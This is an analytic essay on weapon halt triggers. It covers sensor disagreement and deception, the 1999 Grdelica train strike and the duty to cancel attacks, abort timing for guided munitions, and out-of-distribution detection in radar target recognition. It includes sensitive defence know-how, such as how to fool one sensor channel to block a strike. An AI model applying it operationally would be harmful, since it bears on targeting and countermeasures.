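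Counting the working sources, as a Patriot battery could have done before going on watch, would probably have been more useful. On the *Gettysburg* the count would have been low for most of the week. Business Insider reports that early in the deployment the Navy had identified "significant degradation" in the ship's core system for working with other units, so commanders could have known about much of this before the ship reached the Red Sea.

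### Innocent disagreements

Sensors can disagree when nothing is wrong, because they measure different things. A radar receiver picks up emissions, and a camera records shapes. If the loitering munition's receiver gives 0.9 to "radar vehicle" and its camera gives 0.8 to "truck", the software calculates a conflict of 0.72, although a mobile radar is often a truck. Dempster's method allows a source to support a group of labels, so the camera's 0.8 can go to "some kind of truck, including radar vehicles". The conflict then falls to zero, and "radar vehicle" keeps its 0.9. Someone has to work out these overlaps in advance for every pair of labels.

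Timing and weather can also make sensors disagree. If the camera looks a second later than the radar, it may have a different object in view. Thin cloud can hide a missile's hot exhaust and leave the infrared picture ambiguous. If the camera confidently labels one real missile in 20 as an aircraft, a trigger that halts engagements when sensors conflict will hold fire on about that share of real missiles. A circling munition can look again, but a ship with a cruise missile on its way may not have time.

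### Sensors that fail together

In the air-defence example, the second radar raised the probability of a missile from 64% to 95%. If both radars are reporting the same false echo, the increase is spurious. This may have happened near Karbala, when two Patriot batteries showed the same missile track.

Shared satellite signals have a similar effect on positions. If they give the two position errors a correlation of 0.9, the normal gap shrinks from 141 m to about 45 m, and D² is a poor guide to how wrong the positions are. Engineers can recalculate the threshold if they know the correlation, but they seldom know it for a new kind of attack or fault.

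Eyer describes a common-mode failure of this kind on the *Gettysburg*. He writes that the ship received faulty command software in which three kinds of message could get stuck: IFF replies, Link 16 position reports and reports of radar emissions. He says one operator recognised the jet from its own radar and pressed a button to report it, but the report never came through. Eyer did not have the Navy's report when he wrote. The Navy later acknowledged software faults affecting the IFF, but his account of the three stuck message types remains unconfirmed.

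If he is right, the ship had three separate ways of recognising a friendly jet that all depended on one program. If each is unavailable 10% of the time and they fail independently, all three are unavailable one time in 1,000. If a shared software fault also disables all three 1% of the time, the figure rises to about one in 90. Testing each one separately would not reveal this difference, so testers would have to look for occasions when all three failed together.

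### Deceiving one channel

A trigger that halts an engagement when sensors conflict would make a weapon harder to misdirect but easier to stop. An enemy would have to deceive every sensor the trigger compares to make the weapon strike the wrong object, but only one to prevent a strike. For example, a radar crew might park beside a fire so that the munition's infrared camera sees something unlike a radar, while its receiver still identifies the signal correctly.

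Whether a weapon should halt when its sensors disagree depends on what the weapon is for. If a munition attacking a radar halts, its owner loses an attack and nearby civilians are not harmed. A ship that holds fire because a missile has imitated one friendly signal may be hit. Encryption makes a Mode 5 reply very hard to fake, which is a reason to give that reply more weight than a heat signature that anyone can fake. Checking for disagreement won't catch decoys that imitate a target in several channels at once, because the sensors will agree.

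### Weapons with one seeker

Small, cheap munitions often carry a single camera or radar. The software can compare successive images, but they all share the weaknesses of the sensor and the classifier. Suppose a classifier assigns 0.9 to "radar vehicle" and 0.1 to "unknown" in each of ten frames. Dempster's rule, applied as if the frames were independent evidence, leaves one part in ten billion for "unknown". If the object is a tractor that the classifier always mistakes for a radar vehicle, the ten frames provide about as much evidence as one.

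Such a weapon can still compare what its seeker detects with information from before the launch, such as the target's expected position and apparent size. This would catch a seeker that has switched to a different object in flight. It would not have helped over the Red Sea, where the cruiser's radar had located the jets correctly but they had been misidentified.

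## Stopping a weapon after release and the Grdelica bridge strike of 1999

On 12 April 1999 an American aircraft attacked a railway bridge at Grdelica, in southern Serbia, and hit a passenger train. The crew had identified the bridge correctly, so a comparison between sensors would have found nothing wrong. The train came into view only after the first weapon was in flight. A person was guiding the weapon, so it was not autonomous, but an automatic trigger would have had the same few seconds to stop the attack.

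### The attack

The strike came in the third week of NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia. The fullest official account is the *Final Report to the Prosecutor*, in which a committee advised the prosecutor of the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia on whether to investigate the campaign. At about 11:40 a five-carriage train travelling south from Belgrade was crossing the bridge when the first weapon cut its second passenger coach in half. The bridge was still standing, so the operator picked another aim point, at the opposite end from where the train had come, and launched again. The train had slid forward, and the second weapon hit parts of it too.

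The committee counted at least ten dead. Human Rights Watch's *Civilian Deaths in NATO Air Campaign* (2000) gives 20. The Serbian Ministry of Defence's *Twenty Years of Rocketing the Train in Grdelica* (2019) reports 15 identified victims and assumes that more than 50 people died.

The committee describes the weapons as laser-guided, but it also quotes the US deputy defence secretary, John Hamre, who called them electro-optically guided, meaning guided by a camera. A New York Times report cited in Amnesty International's *NATO Intervention in Yugoslavia, “Collateral Damage” or Unlawful Killings?* (2000) identified the aircraft as a two-seat F-15E and the weapon as an AGM-130. The US Air Force's *AGM-130 Missile* describes this as a rocket-boosted bomb with a television or infrared camera in its nose. A radio link sends the picture to the cockpit, where a weapons officer can steer the bomb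 by hand or lock its guidance on to the target.

### How much time the operator had

NATO's commander, General Wesley Clark, said the next day that the pilot had been staring at the aim point on a 5-inch screen and saw a flash of movement "with less than a second to go". By then, Clark said, the bomb was locked and the pilot could not divert it. Clark then played the video, in which the train seems to rush on to the bridge.

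In January 2000 the Frankfurter Rundschau, a German newspaper, reported that the video had run at about three times its real speed. CBS News' *Did NATO Alter Bombing Tape?* reports that a Pentagon spokesman said converting the footage normally speeds it up, while a NATO spokesman blamed a software error on the analysts' computers. NATO's Jamie Shea told Amnesty International that staff sped the tapes up because analysts had so many to watch. NATO had learned of the problem in October 1999 and confirmed it, but did not announce it and kept the fast version on its website.

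If Clark took his estimate from the fast video, the "less than a second" he gave would really be less than about three seconds. Ekkehard Wenz, a German who analysed the footage, argued in a technical report that the operator had considerably more time and had targeted the train on purpose. The committee answered that even on Wenz's estimate the operator had "less than 7 or 8 seconds in all probability". It also rejected the claim of intent, because the train appeared only while the bomb was falling and the crosshairs stayed on the bridge throughout, apart from a drop of a couple of feet shortly before impact.

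Clark's remark that the bomb was locked does not fully explain why it was not diverted. According to FAS's *AGM-130*, the weapons officer locks the tracker or steers by hand from 15 seconds before impact, and can still adjust a locked aim point. Those adjustments were meant for small corrections, so diverting the bomb would have required steering it by hand.

The geometry of the approach may explain why the train seemed to appear suddenly. This example assumes that the bomb flies at 250 m/s, the track runs across its path, and the camera's picture is 6 degrees wide and centred on the aim point. At *t* seconds before impact, the bomb is 250*t* metres away and the picture covers about 13*t* metres on either side of the aim point. Each edge of the picture therefore moves towards the aim point at 13 m/s, while a train at 80 km/h approaches at 22 m/s, only 9 m/s faster. Since the bomb hit the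 second coach, the front of the train was probably about 55 m past the aim point by then. On these figures, the train entered the picture six seconds before impact. At 100 km/h it would have entered less than four seconds before, and at 60 km/h about 15 seconds before. Because the result depends so heavily on the train's speed, this arithmetic cannot settle the dispute between Clark and Wenz.

FAS gives the bomb's range as 15 to 40 nautical miles, so at 250 m/s it would have flown for about two to five minutes. The train would have been between 2.4 and 6.5 km from the bridge at launch, and a check before launch would have had to cover that much of the line. Amnesty International argued that the attacking aircraft or another one could have flown over the area first and waited for the train to cross.

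### The second weapon

The crew knew before the second launch that there was a train on the bridge. Clark said the pilot realised he had hit the train, believed he still had to accomplish his mission, and circled back. He aimed at the other end of the bridge, but smoke and cloud covered the bridge as the bomb approached, and he recognised the train only at the last instant.

The committee cites an estimate from Wenz's study that the bridge was 50 m long. On a bridge that short, no aim point could have kept a 2,000-pound warhead a safe distance from a train standing on it.

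There was time to stop the attack, because the aircraft had to turn round and fly another approach. Either of two rules would have stopped it. One would require new approval whenever the first weapon has hit something other than its target. The other would halt the attack if smoke hides the aim point, which software can detect from the loss of contrast. Waiting would probably have done little harm to the mission, since a bridge does not move, and Amnesty International pointed out that NATO had never argued that destroying it at that moment was worth the likely deaths.

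### Why the committee recommended no investigation

The committee asked whether the law was clear enough to support a prosecution, whether applying it to the facts reasonably suggested a violation, and whether credible information tended to show that individuals had committed crimes within the tribunal's jurisdiction. It considered the bridge a legitimate military objective because NATO said it was on a supply route for Serb forces in Kosovo. For the first bomb, it found that the operator's failure to recognise the train within a very short time was not a sufficient basis for an investigation.

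The committee's members disagreed about whether the pilot or weapons officer was reckless in the second launch, but they agreed that the incident did not meet the criteria for an investigation. They also found no information that called for investigating more senior commanders. The report does not explain how the members who saw possible recklessness reached this agreement with the others. The prosecutor, Carla del Ponte, accepted the advice and told the Security Council that NATO had made some mistakes but had not deliberately targeted civilians, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. Says NATO Didn’t Commit War Crimes*.

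The committee worked only from documents, most of them public, and did not travel to Yugoslavia. CBS News (2000) reported that the committee did not interview anyone who had directed or carried out the bombing. The committee's conclusion is therefore weak evidence about what the operator could have done. The committee was also assessing criminal liability, and a crew can miss a feasible chance to stop an attack without committing a crime.

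### Ways to call off a weapon in flight

Small loitering munitions have the most developed abort functions. GlobalSecurity.org's *Switchblade* reproduces the US Army's January 2022 requirements for a portable loitering missile. The operator must be able to wave the missile off, meaning break off the attack and redirect it, as late as four seconds before impact. The missile must disarm itself when waved off, and the operator must also be able to destroy it by command. An earlier Army filing, quoted in Army Technology's *US Army seeks suicide drone loitering munitions*, also lists the options to loiter, abort, redirect and disarm.

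The requirements leave the operator little time to use these functions. By day, in clear weather, the operator must be able to recognise people from 250 m away. The Switchblade 300, a missile of this class, has a top speed of 100 mph, or 45 m/s, and covers 250 m in 5.6 seconds. If the last chance to wave off comes four seconds before impact, the operator has 1.6 seconds to notice a person and react. At the cruising speed of 63 mph, the operator would have almost five seconds. At night, the minimum requirement is to recognise a vehicle from 200 m. The Army listed night recognition of people only as an objective, which a manufacturer may fail to reach.

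Some munitions can also land after an abort. Teledyne FLIR says that an operator can remotely disarm, recover and reuse its Rogue 1 (Shephard, *Teledyne FLIR introduces Rogue 1 recoverable loitering munition system*, 2024). This makes halting cheaper, since the owner keeps the weapon. Teledyne FLIR is one of two companies with contracts to supply loitering munitions to the US Marine Corps, which finished operational testing in 2026. *Marine Corps Completes the Early Capability Release of OPF-Light* (Vander Velde, 2026) lists what the tests covered, from mission planning to simulated engagement, and the list does not include aborts.

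Large missiles allow more time to intervene during flight but less at the end. The US Navy's Tomahawk cruise missile has had a two-way satellite link since 2004. According to NAVAIR's *Tomahawk*, a controller can switch it to any of 15 stored targets or to new coordinates, and it can loiter over an area. A controller who learns ten minutes before impact that refugees have reached the target can send the missile elsewhere. NAVAIR describes the on-board camera as a source of damage information, not a live view of the final approach, so the link is little use if something changes in the last few seconds.

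All these methods need a working link, which an enemy can jam. FAS mentions a proposed autonomous AGM-130 with a laser-scanning seeker that would have found the target itself. The designers expected it to reduce the crew's workload and eliminate the data-link pod, which was vulnerable to countermeasures. Without the link, the crew would have had no way to intervene after launch.

The Anglo-French Storm Shadow already works without a data link. Airforce Technology describes it as a fire-and-forget missile whose infrared seeker repeatedly compares the target area with stored images. If it fails to find its target and the risk to civilians is high, it can reportedly fly on to a preset crash point. This automatic halt trigger has the advantage that planners choose the crash point with maps and time to think.

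### The time budget

A weapon that accelerates sideways at *a* for *t* seconds moves ½*at*² off its course. At 3 g, or 29.4 m/s², moving 100 m takes √(2 × 100 / 29.4) = 2.6 seconds. At 250 m/s the weapon covers 650 m in that time, so if the abort starts closer than that, the weapon will miss the target by less than 100 m.

The table gives the largest miss for aborts that start at different times. The last column is for a heavier or less agile weapon that can manage only 1 g.

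| Time before impact | Distance from target at 250 m/s | Largest miss at 3 g | Largest miss at 1 g |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 seconds | 1,750 m | 720 m | 240 m |
| 5 seconds | 1,250 m | 370 m | 120 m |
| 2.6 seconds | 650 m | 100 m | 33 m |
| 1 second | 250 m | 15 m | 5 m |

The distance a weapon can be diverted from its target grows with the square of the time left before impact, so a second lost early reduces that distance far more than a second lost late. The more agile weapon can reach an empty field 300 m from the target if it is diverted five seconds before impact, but not if it is diverted three seconds before.

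These times start when the weapon begins to turn. If a person needs two seconds to recognise the problem and act, and the link adds half a second, a 100 m miss at 3 g takes 5.1 seconds in total, and the problem must be visible from 1,280 m. An automatic trigger on board might need only 0.4 seconds, including the time to check that the problem persists for ten video frames, so it could act on a problem that became visible only 750 m away.

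The AGM-130's speed is classified, so these figures fit Grdelica only roughly. If the operator had one second, as Clark said, the bomb could not have been steered clear of the train. With seven seconds and the same human and link delays, the bomb would have had 4.5 seconds to turn, enough to miss by about 300 m at 3 g or 100 m at 1 g. A 2,000-pound bomb can throw lethal fragments several hundred metres, so some passengers might have died even after a prompt abort. Fewer people would probably have died, provided the bomb did not hit houses.

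Disarming the warhead takes less time than turning the weapon away, because its path does not have to change, but the weapon still hits something. A one-tonne weapon at 250 m/s carries about 31 megajoules of kinetic energy, roughly the energy of 7 kg of TNT, whereas the AGM-130's standard warhead holds about 430 kg of explosive. An inert bomb that hit a train could wreck part of one coach but would spare most of the others.

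### Detecting a changed scene

An automatic trigger at Grdelica would have needed to detect a large object moving into the picture, which is one of the easier tasks in computer vision. Software aligns successive frames so that the ground stays still, then looks for anything that moves. The field of view is a harder problem. A picture 20 degrees wide would have shown the train in the earlier example throughout the bomb's approach. But if that picture is 1,000 pixels across, a person 750 m away is about two pixels wide. In the 6-degree picture the person would be about six pixels wide, which is still very few for a detector. A weapon that has to detect both trains and pedestrians needs two cameras or one that zooms, and either adds cost.

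As with the munition's check for civilians, a camera image that shows nobody is weak evidence that nobody is there. Suppose there is a 10% chance that someone is close to the target, and the camera would detect a person there in time in 60% of cases. If it detects nobody, the chance that someone is there falls only to 4.3%. A trigger based on person detection is still worth having, since it would halt the attack in six out of ten cases where someone is there.

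If the target is mobile, the trigger must also detect whether it has left. A camera can check for this, whereas a limit on the age of the sighting only allows for the possibility. The weapon can halt unless the target is within, say, 50 m of its expected position, provided that its classifier recognises the target.

A bridge does not move, so a weapon can compare its view with the picture that planners used. The kind of matching Storm Shadow performs is good at confirming that the target is there but much less sensitive to added objects. From 1,280 m, a car covers about 440 pixels of a million-pixel image with a 6-degree view, or 0.04%, so a car driving on to the bridge would hardly change a score for the whole picture. Thick smoke would change the score a great deal. Whole-picture matching might therefore have stopped the second weapon at Grdelica, but it could easily miss a single car.

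Designers can make the comparison more sensitive by dividing the picture into tiles and checking each one. But with 400 tiles and a false-alarm rate of one in 1,000 per tile, about a third of pictures would contain at least one false alarm. Reducing that to one picture in 100 would require a rate of about one in 40,000 per tile. Shadows, wet roads and parked cars make that rate hard to reach, and the stored image may be a satellite photograph taken in another season and from another angle. Much of the research on change detection compares overhead images taken months or years apart to find new buildings, so its results are of little use in predicting how well a weapon would detect a car that arrives during a ten-second approach.

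### The duty to cancel or suspend an attack

Article 57(2)(b) of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires attackers to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes clear that the objective is not a military one or has special protection. They must also do so if it becomes clear that the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. The United States is not a party to the protocol, but the ICRC considers this duty part of customary law, which binds all states.

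The US halting rule in Directive 3000.09 depends on the commander's intent, but Article 57 applies regardless of it. The second attack at Grdelica was well within the crew's orders, as Clark described them. Amnesty International argued that it still appeared to violate Article 57, because the crew knew about the train, even if smoke hid its exact position. That argument seems stronger than the committee's brief treatment of the second bomb, which does not mention the article. The case over the first bomb is much weaker, because the operator may have been unable to act by the time anything became clear.

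The phrase "becomes clear" is hard to apply to an autonomous weapon. In the Lieber Institute's *Addressing Uncertainty in the Use of Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025), the law professor Charles Trumbull writes that the law of armed conflict requires judgements specific to the context, and that people cannot delegate these obligations to machines. If he is right, a camera that registers a train has not made anything clear in the legal sense. If the weapon has no link to its operators, nobody learns of the train, and an attacker could argue that the duty to halt the attack never arose. The side that learned least from its weapons would then have the lightest obligations, a result most lawyers would resist. One answer is that Article 57 also requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify their targets, so they may have to keep a link open, or choose a time and place where little can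 change.

Trumbull takes this second approach. He points out that circumstances can also change while an ordinary long-range missile is in flight, and that the law requires reasonable decisions made in good faith, not certainty. He imagines a weapon that recognises 99% of armoured vehicles but also mistakes one school bus in ten for an armoured vehicle. Its commander could use it at night, when the buses are empty, and keep it 500 feet away from schools. Both precautions are taken before launch, and at Grdelica such precautions would have helped only if somebody had checked the railway timetable.

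A machine can arguably do part of the job without making a legal judgement. A trigger that halts the attack whenever any person appears within 100 m does not weigh lives against military advantage. It halts every attack in which a human would have had to weigh them, including many that the human would have allowed to continue. Whoever sets the 100 m limit has made that judgement cautiously in advance. The limit causes more false halts, which a commander attacking an important target might not accept.

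The argument applies only to facts that a sensor can detect. A bridge, like the bus that carries soldiers for a while, can stop being a military objective when its use changes. If Serb forces had stopped using the line through Grdelica an hour before the strike, the bridge would have looked the same in every video frame. Only someone with outside information could have known to cancel the strike, and they would have needed a link to the weapon while it still had room to turn away.

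## Detecting unfamiliar inputs in radar target recognition

Engineers can prepare for conditions they anticipate, for example by writing a check for moving objects such as trains or by testing over snow. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is for conditions that nobody anticipated, and it scores how much an input differs from the training data. Much of the public research on military targets uses radar images of vehicles.

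### Radar images of vehicles

A synthetic aperture radar (SAR) sends pulses from a moving aircraft and combines the echoes as if one very long antenna had received them all. It can image the ground by day or night and through cloud, but the image looks little like a photograph. Metal corners that reflect the beam straight back appear as bright points, and a vehicle casts a radar shadow whose length depends on the depression angle, the beam's angle below the horizontal.

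The standard dataset is MSTAR, which the US Air Force Research Laboratory and the Pentagon's research agency DARPA released in the late 1990s. It shows ten types of vehicle, including two tanks, a truck and a bulldozer. Developers usually train on images from a depression angle of 17 degrees and test on images from 15 degrees. Neural networks now score about 99% on this test, according to *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (Shaya, 2026). *ATRNet-STAR* (2025) reports that more than half of the studies in this field still rely on MSTAR, although the dataset shows only one grass scene.

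Real SAR images are expensive to collect, so some developers train on simulated ones. *Combining SAR Simulators to Train ATR Models with Synthetic Data* (2025) describes how such models generalise poorly to real measurements. The SAMPLE dataset pairs MSTAR images with simulations of the same vehicles at the same angles, which lets researchers measure the gap.

A classifier trained on MSTAR has to give one of ten answers. Its last layer produces a number for each type, called a logit, and the softmax formula turns the logits *z*₁ to *z*₁₀ into shares:

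pᵢ = e^(zᵢ) / (e^(z₁) + … + e^(z₁₀))

The classifier's scores for the ten target types always add up to 1, so nothing is left over for "none of these", even when the image shows a tractor. Developers can add an eleventh class, "other", but they have to train it on examples, and no set of examples covers everything that isn't one of the ten.

### Scores for unfamiliarity

Most OOD scores use numbers that the classifier has already computed. These include the logits and the features *f*, the list of numbers that the last layer uses to compute the logits.

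- Maximum softmax probability, the classifier's "confidence", is the largest share, max pᵢ. A low value suggests an unfamiliar input.
- Energy is E = −log(e^(z₁) + … + e^(z₁₀)). High energy suggests an unfamiliar input. According to *ASAT* (2025), energy is less prone to overconfidence than softmax scores.
- Mahalanobis distance is the smallest value, over all classes *c*, of √((f − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ_c)). Here μ_c is the average of the features for class *c*, and Σ records how much the features normally vary, singly and together.
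- Nearest-neighbour distance is the distance from *f* to the *k*-th closest set of features in the training data, after scaling every set to length 1. It needs no assumption about how the features are distributed, whereas the Mahalanobis distance assumes a bell curve around each class average.
- A generative score needs a second model, which learns what training images look like. One kind compresses an image x and rebuilds it as x̂, and the score is the reconstruction error ‖x − x̂‖². Another kind estimates the likelihood of the image directly, and a low likelihood suggests an unfamiliar input.

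The Mahalanobis formula treats a difference as large only if it is rare in the training images. Suppose one feature tracked a tank's length, with a standard deviation of 0.2 m across the training images, and another tracked its shadow's length, with a standard deviation of 2 m. An object 1 m longer than average with an average shadow would be five standard deviations from the average. An object of average length with a shadow 2 m too long would be only one standard deviation away, although its plain distance from the average would be greater.

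### One tractor, two verdicts

Suppose a classifier is trained to recognize only tanks, troop carriers and trucks, and its designers set the thresholds for two checks so that nearly all vehicles of these types pass. The softmax check halts the attack when the highest class probability is below 90%, and the energy check halts it when the energy score is above −8.

| Image | Logits (tank, carrier, truck) | Maximum softmax | Energy |
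|---|---|---|---|
| A tank much like those in training | 12, 6, 5 | 99.7%, passes | −12.0, passes |
| A tractor | −4, −3, 4 | 99.9%, passes | −4.0, halts |
| A troop carrier from an awkward angle | 10.8, 11, 2 | 55%, halts | −11.6, passes |

The tractor passes the softmax check with a higher score than the real tank because softmax depends only on the differences between logits, and the "truck" logit is far above the other two. Energy also depends on how high the logits are. All three logits are low for the tractor, perhaps because the image contains few of the patterns that the network learned to detect.

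The troop carrier fails the softmax check because the network cannot tell it from a tank. If both are permitted targets, the resulting halt is probably a false alarm. The energy check would still pass a tractor with strong truck-like features and a "truck" logit of 12, so neither score is safe to use alone. A trigger that halted when either check failed would stop the attack on the tractor, but also the one on the troop carrier.

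*A Bayesian Nonparametric Perspective on Mahalanobis Distance for Out of Distribution Detection* (2025) summarises a set of benchmarks in which no detection method performed best on every dataset and results depended on the network used to extract features.

### AUROC and false alarms

Researchers usually report a score's quality as its AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of unfamiliar inputs that the score correctly flags against the share of familiar inputs that it wrongly flags, at every threshold. The area equals the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar input gets a more unusual score than a randomly chosen familiar one. It is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for perfect separation.

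A weapon works at one threshold, and AUROC averages over all of them, including many that no commander would use. A more practical measure is the false-alarm rate at 95% detection, often written FPR95. To find it, testers set the threshold so that the score catches 95% of unfamiliar inputs, and count how many familiar ones it flags. (Some papers define it the other way round, fixing the share of familiar inputs that pass, so readers have to check.)

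If the scores of familiar and unfamiliar inputs follow bell curves of equal width, with centres *d* standard deviations apart, the AUROC is Φ(d/√2) and the false-alarm rate at 95% detection is Φ(1.645 − d). Here Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x.

| AUROC | Distance between centres, *d* | Familiar inputs flagged at 95% detection |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 1.8 | 43% |
| 0.95 | 2.3 | 25% |
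| 0.99 | 3.3 | 5% |
| 0.9975 | 4.0 | 1% |

On these assumptions, even a trigger with an AUROC of 0.90 would halt more than four in ten attacks on familiar vehicles.

Measured results follow the same pattern. *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) reports both measures for many scores on a photograph classifier. With nature photographs from iNaturalist as the unfamiliar inputs, energy has an AUROC of 0.906 and flags 31% of familiar images at 95% detection, compared with 0.884 and 43% for maximum softmax.

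AUROC also does not account for how rare unfamiliar inputs are. *Benchmarking Suite for Synthetic Aperture Radar Imagery Anomaly Detection (SARIAD) Algorithms* (2025) warns that AUROC can look too optimistic when one class is much larger than the other. If one object in 100 is unfamiliar, a score with an AUROC of 0.99 and its threshold set as in the table would correctly halt 95 attacks in 10,000 and wrongly halt 495. AUROC alone cannot determine how many false halts a commander should accept.

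### What "out of distribution" refers to

Some radar researchers use "out-of-distribution" to describe an ordinary target. Rouzoumka, Pinsolle and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Radar Detection with Complex VAEs*, looked for weak echoes from targets at sea. Traditional detectors often assume that clutter, the unwanted echo from waves, follows a bell curve. For one such detector, this assumption gives a false-alarm probability of e^(−λ) at a threshold λ. Real sea clutter has more extreme values than a bell curve would have, so the actual false-alarm rate differs from the calculated one.

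Researchers trained an autoencoder, a generative model that compresses and rebuilds its input, only on radar echoes that contained no target. Anything it rebuilt badly counted as out of distribution. On simulated clutter and real sea recordings, it detected more targets than traditional detectors at the same false-alarm rate. The researchers set the threshold from measured clutter instead of an assumed curve, and designers of halt triggers could do the same.

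A halt trigger could not use this definition, because it would halt for every boat and carry on over empty sea. *GEPC* (Rouzoumka, Pinsolle and colleagues, 2026), from the same group, also counts targets and other anomalies in clutter as out of distribution, this time in SAR images. The SARIAD benchmark treats the presence of a target as the "anomaly" in MSTAR itself. A procurement officer who read that a method had detected anomalies well on MSTAR could easily conclude that it recognised unfamiliar vehicles, even though nobody had tested that.

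Even when "out-of-distribution" does mean unfamiliar, it covers different things. *Out-of-distribution detection in 3D applications* (Li, Kang and colleagues, 2025) separates objects of a new class, known objects with unusual characteristics, such as a car with a trailer, and changes in appearance caused by light or weather. Researchers call the first a semantic shift and the last a covariate shift. The difference matters for a weapon because its classifier is certain to misname a type it has no name for, but may still correctly identify a known type in new weather, in which case a halt could be a false alarm.

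### Vehicle types left out of training

The obvious way to test an OOD trigger is to leave some vehicle types out of training and check whether the score flags them. In *Adaptive Residual Transformation for Enhanced Feature-Based OOD Detection in SAR Imagery*, Lee and Kim (2024) trained a network on five MSTAR types (a self-propelled howitzer and four light armoured vehicles) and treated the other five as unknown. Maximum softmax probability separated the two groups fairly well.

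Lee and Kim then swapped the groups, and the known and unknown vehicles overlapped much more, although the best threshold hardly moved. A developer who had tested only the first arrangement would have approved a trigger that does badly in the second. The swap worsened the result even though Lee and Kim set each threshold using all the test images, including those of unknown vehicles, which a weapon's designers cannot do for vehicles they have never seen.

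Flynn, Ebersole and Zelnio (2025), in *The Comparability of Model Fusion to Measured Data in Confuser Rejection*, tried to train the network to reject strangers. They used SAMPLE+, a version of SAMPLE with more vehicles, which Lewis, Ashby and Zelnio (2023), in *SAMPLE with a side of MSTAR*, had proposed for this kind of experiment. The vehicles fell into three groups:

- ten mission targets, which the network had to name;
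- three "in-library confusers", which appeared in training without their names;
- the remaining types, or "out-of-library confusers", which appeared only in the test.

The score was the length of the feature vector, ‖f‖. Training pushed this length above 50 for mission targets and towards zero for the in-library confusers, in the hope that vehicles outside the library would also produce short vectors. The length was averaged over 25 networks trained from different random starting points. Training used simulated images and 0 to 250 real ones, and all the test images were real.

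Averaging across the 25 networks reduces errors that differ from one network to another. But all 25 were trained on the same images, so an unfamiliar type that resembles a mission target may well fool them all (a common-mode failure). The threshold was chosen to maximize the gap between the share of confusers caught and the share of mission targets wrongly rejected. By this rule, a threshold that catches 90% of confusers and wrongly rejects 20% of mission targets is better than one that catches 99% and wrongly rejects 35%. A commander attacking near a town might prefer the second because it misses fewer confusers.

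Shaya tested a subtler omission using ATRNet-STAR, a dataset of 40 civilian vehicle types in five scenes and at four depression angles. The network trained on all 40 types, but 10 of them had no training images at the test angle. Shaya compared the results for these 10 with those from an earlier run in which no type had training images at that angle.

| Gap between training and test angle | Accuracy when no type had images at the test angle | Accuracy on the 10 missing types when the others did | Images of missing types given the name of one of the other 30 |
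|---|---|---|---|
| 15° | 71.0% | 68.6% | 26.4% |
| 30° | 41.0% | 28.7% | 68.7% |
| 45° | 22.4% | 9.0% | 89.5% |

The network recognized the missing types less well when the other 30 had images at the test angle, although every type had the same number of training images in both runs. Shaya attributes this to the network learning to treat a steep-angle view as a sign that the vehicle is one of the types it has seen at that angle. It scored between 69% and 86% on those types, so a user would think it competent at that angle.

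Shaya's remedy doesn't need an OOD score, because the radar's depression angle is always known. The system can compare that angle with the nearest one in the library for each candidate type and pass the image to an analyst when the gap is large. This is a limit on a measured quantity, like a time limit or a geofence. Setting the limit is harder, because the smallest gap that ATRNet-STAR allows is 15 degrees, and average accuracy was already down to 57% there. The limit would have to be below 15 degrees, and finding out how far below would require images at finer angle steps.

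### Simulated training images and real test images

In *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data*, Rainey, Hausmann and colleagues (2025), from US Navy and Air Force laboratories and a contractor, tested whether an OOD score shows when a classifier is going wrong. They trained 50 copies of a network on simulated SAMPLE images with heavy random noise added. Adding the noise raised the share of real tuning images that the networks recognised from 11–26% to 73–92%.

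The score was the distance to the nearest neighbour among the noisy simulated images, with a threshold that should flag 1% of such images. The table gives the range across the four networks examined most closely.

| Test images | Flagged as outliers | Correctly classified |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated, with noise | 1.3–1.6% | 94–96% |
| Simulated, without noise | 48–92% | 91–99% |
| Real, from similar angles | 16–32% | 69–87% |
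| Real, from about 30° (two vehicle types) | 82–96% | 26–81% |
| Photographs of small objects | 100% | No right answer exists |
| Random noise | 100% | No right answer exists |

The score flagged clean simulated images as outliers two or three times as often as real ones, yet the networks classified the simulated images more accurately. At 30 degrees, the network with the most outliers was also the most accurate. Rainey and colleagues concluded that OOD detection cannot replace a measure of accuracy, and they reached a similar conclusion with a second method that also used the networks' features.

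The flags still had some value. On real images from similar angles, the weakest of the four networks correctly identified 76% of the unflagged images and 52% of the flagged ones. A trigger based on the score would have halted on 406 of the 1,345 images. About 194 of those halts would have stopped a wrong identification and 212 a correct one. The trigger would have missed about 223 other wrong identifications.

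For the best network, the trigger would have caught 96 of 172 errors, but almost four in five of its halts would have stopped a correct identification. The trigger's value depends on how easily the weapon can halt and look again.

### Near and far novelty

The nearest-neighbour score flagged every photograph and every random-noise image, all of which are far from anything in a set of radar images. Such inputs are easy to detect but seldom matter, because a munition is more likely to encounter a vehicle type that resembles one on its list.

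Scores do much worse on these near cases. In the photograph results, energy flagged 31% of familiar images when set to catch 95% of the nature photographs, but 77% when set to catch 95% of SSB-hard, a set whose categories lie close to the known ones. The Mahalanobis distance reached an AUROC of 0.90 on pictures of textures but only 0.485 on SSB-hard, slightly worse than chance. *MahaVar* (2026) explains that the relative Mahalanobis distance compares the distance to each class with the distance to the training data as a whole. This raises the AUROC on SSB-hard to 0.72, about level with energy and softmax. *BootOOD* (2025) reports that scores of this kind often stop improving when unfamiliar inputs resemble the known classes.

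A classifier's high confidence does not guarantee that an input is familiar. In *Evidence-Guided Unknown Rejection for High-Confidence Near-Known Unknowns* (2026), a softmax check accepted 388 photographs of unknown aircraft with high confidence. A second check, on whether the evidence in the image supported the label, rejected 375 of them. It rejected only 189 of 281 photographs of birds, so the benefit depends on the subject.

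*A Global Model Approach to Robust Few-Shot SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2023) describes a test that held out three randomly chosen vehicle types of the ten in the MSTAR radar dataset. Models trained on example outliers had more trouble detecting the held-out vehicles than detecting inputs less similar to the training data. Adding more training images of the known types improved detection of the held-out vehicles but did little for the other inputs.

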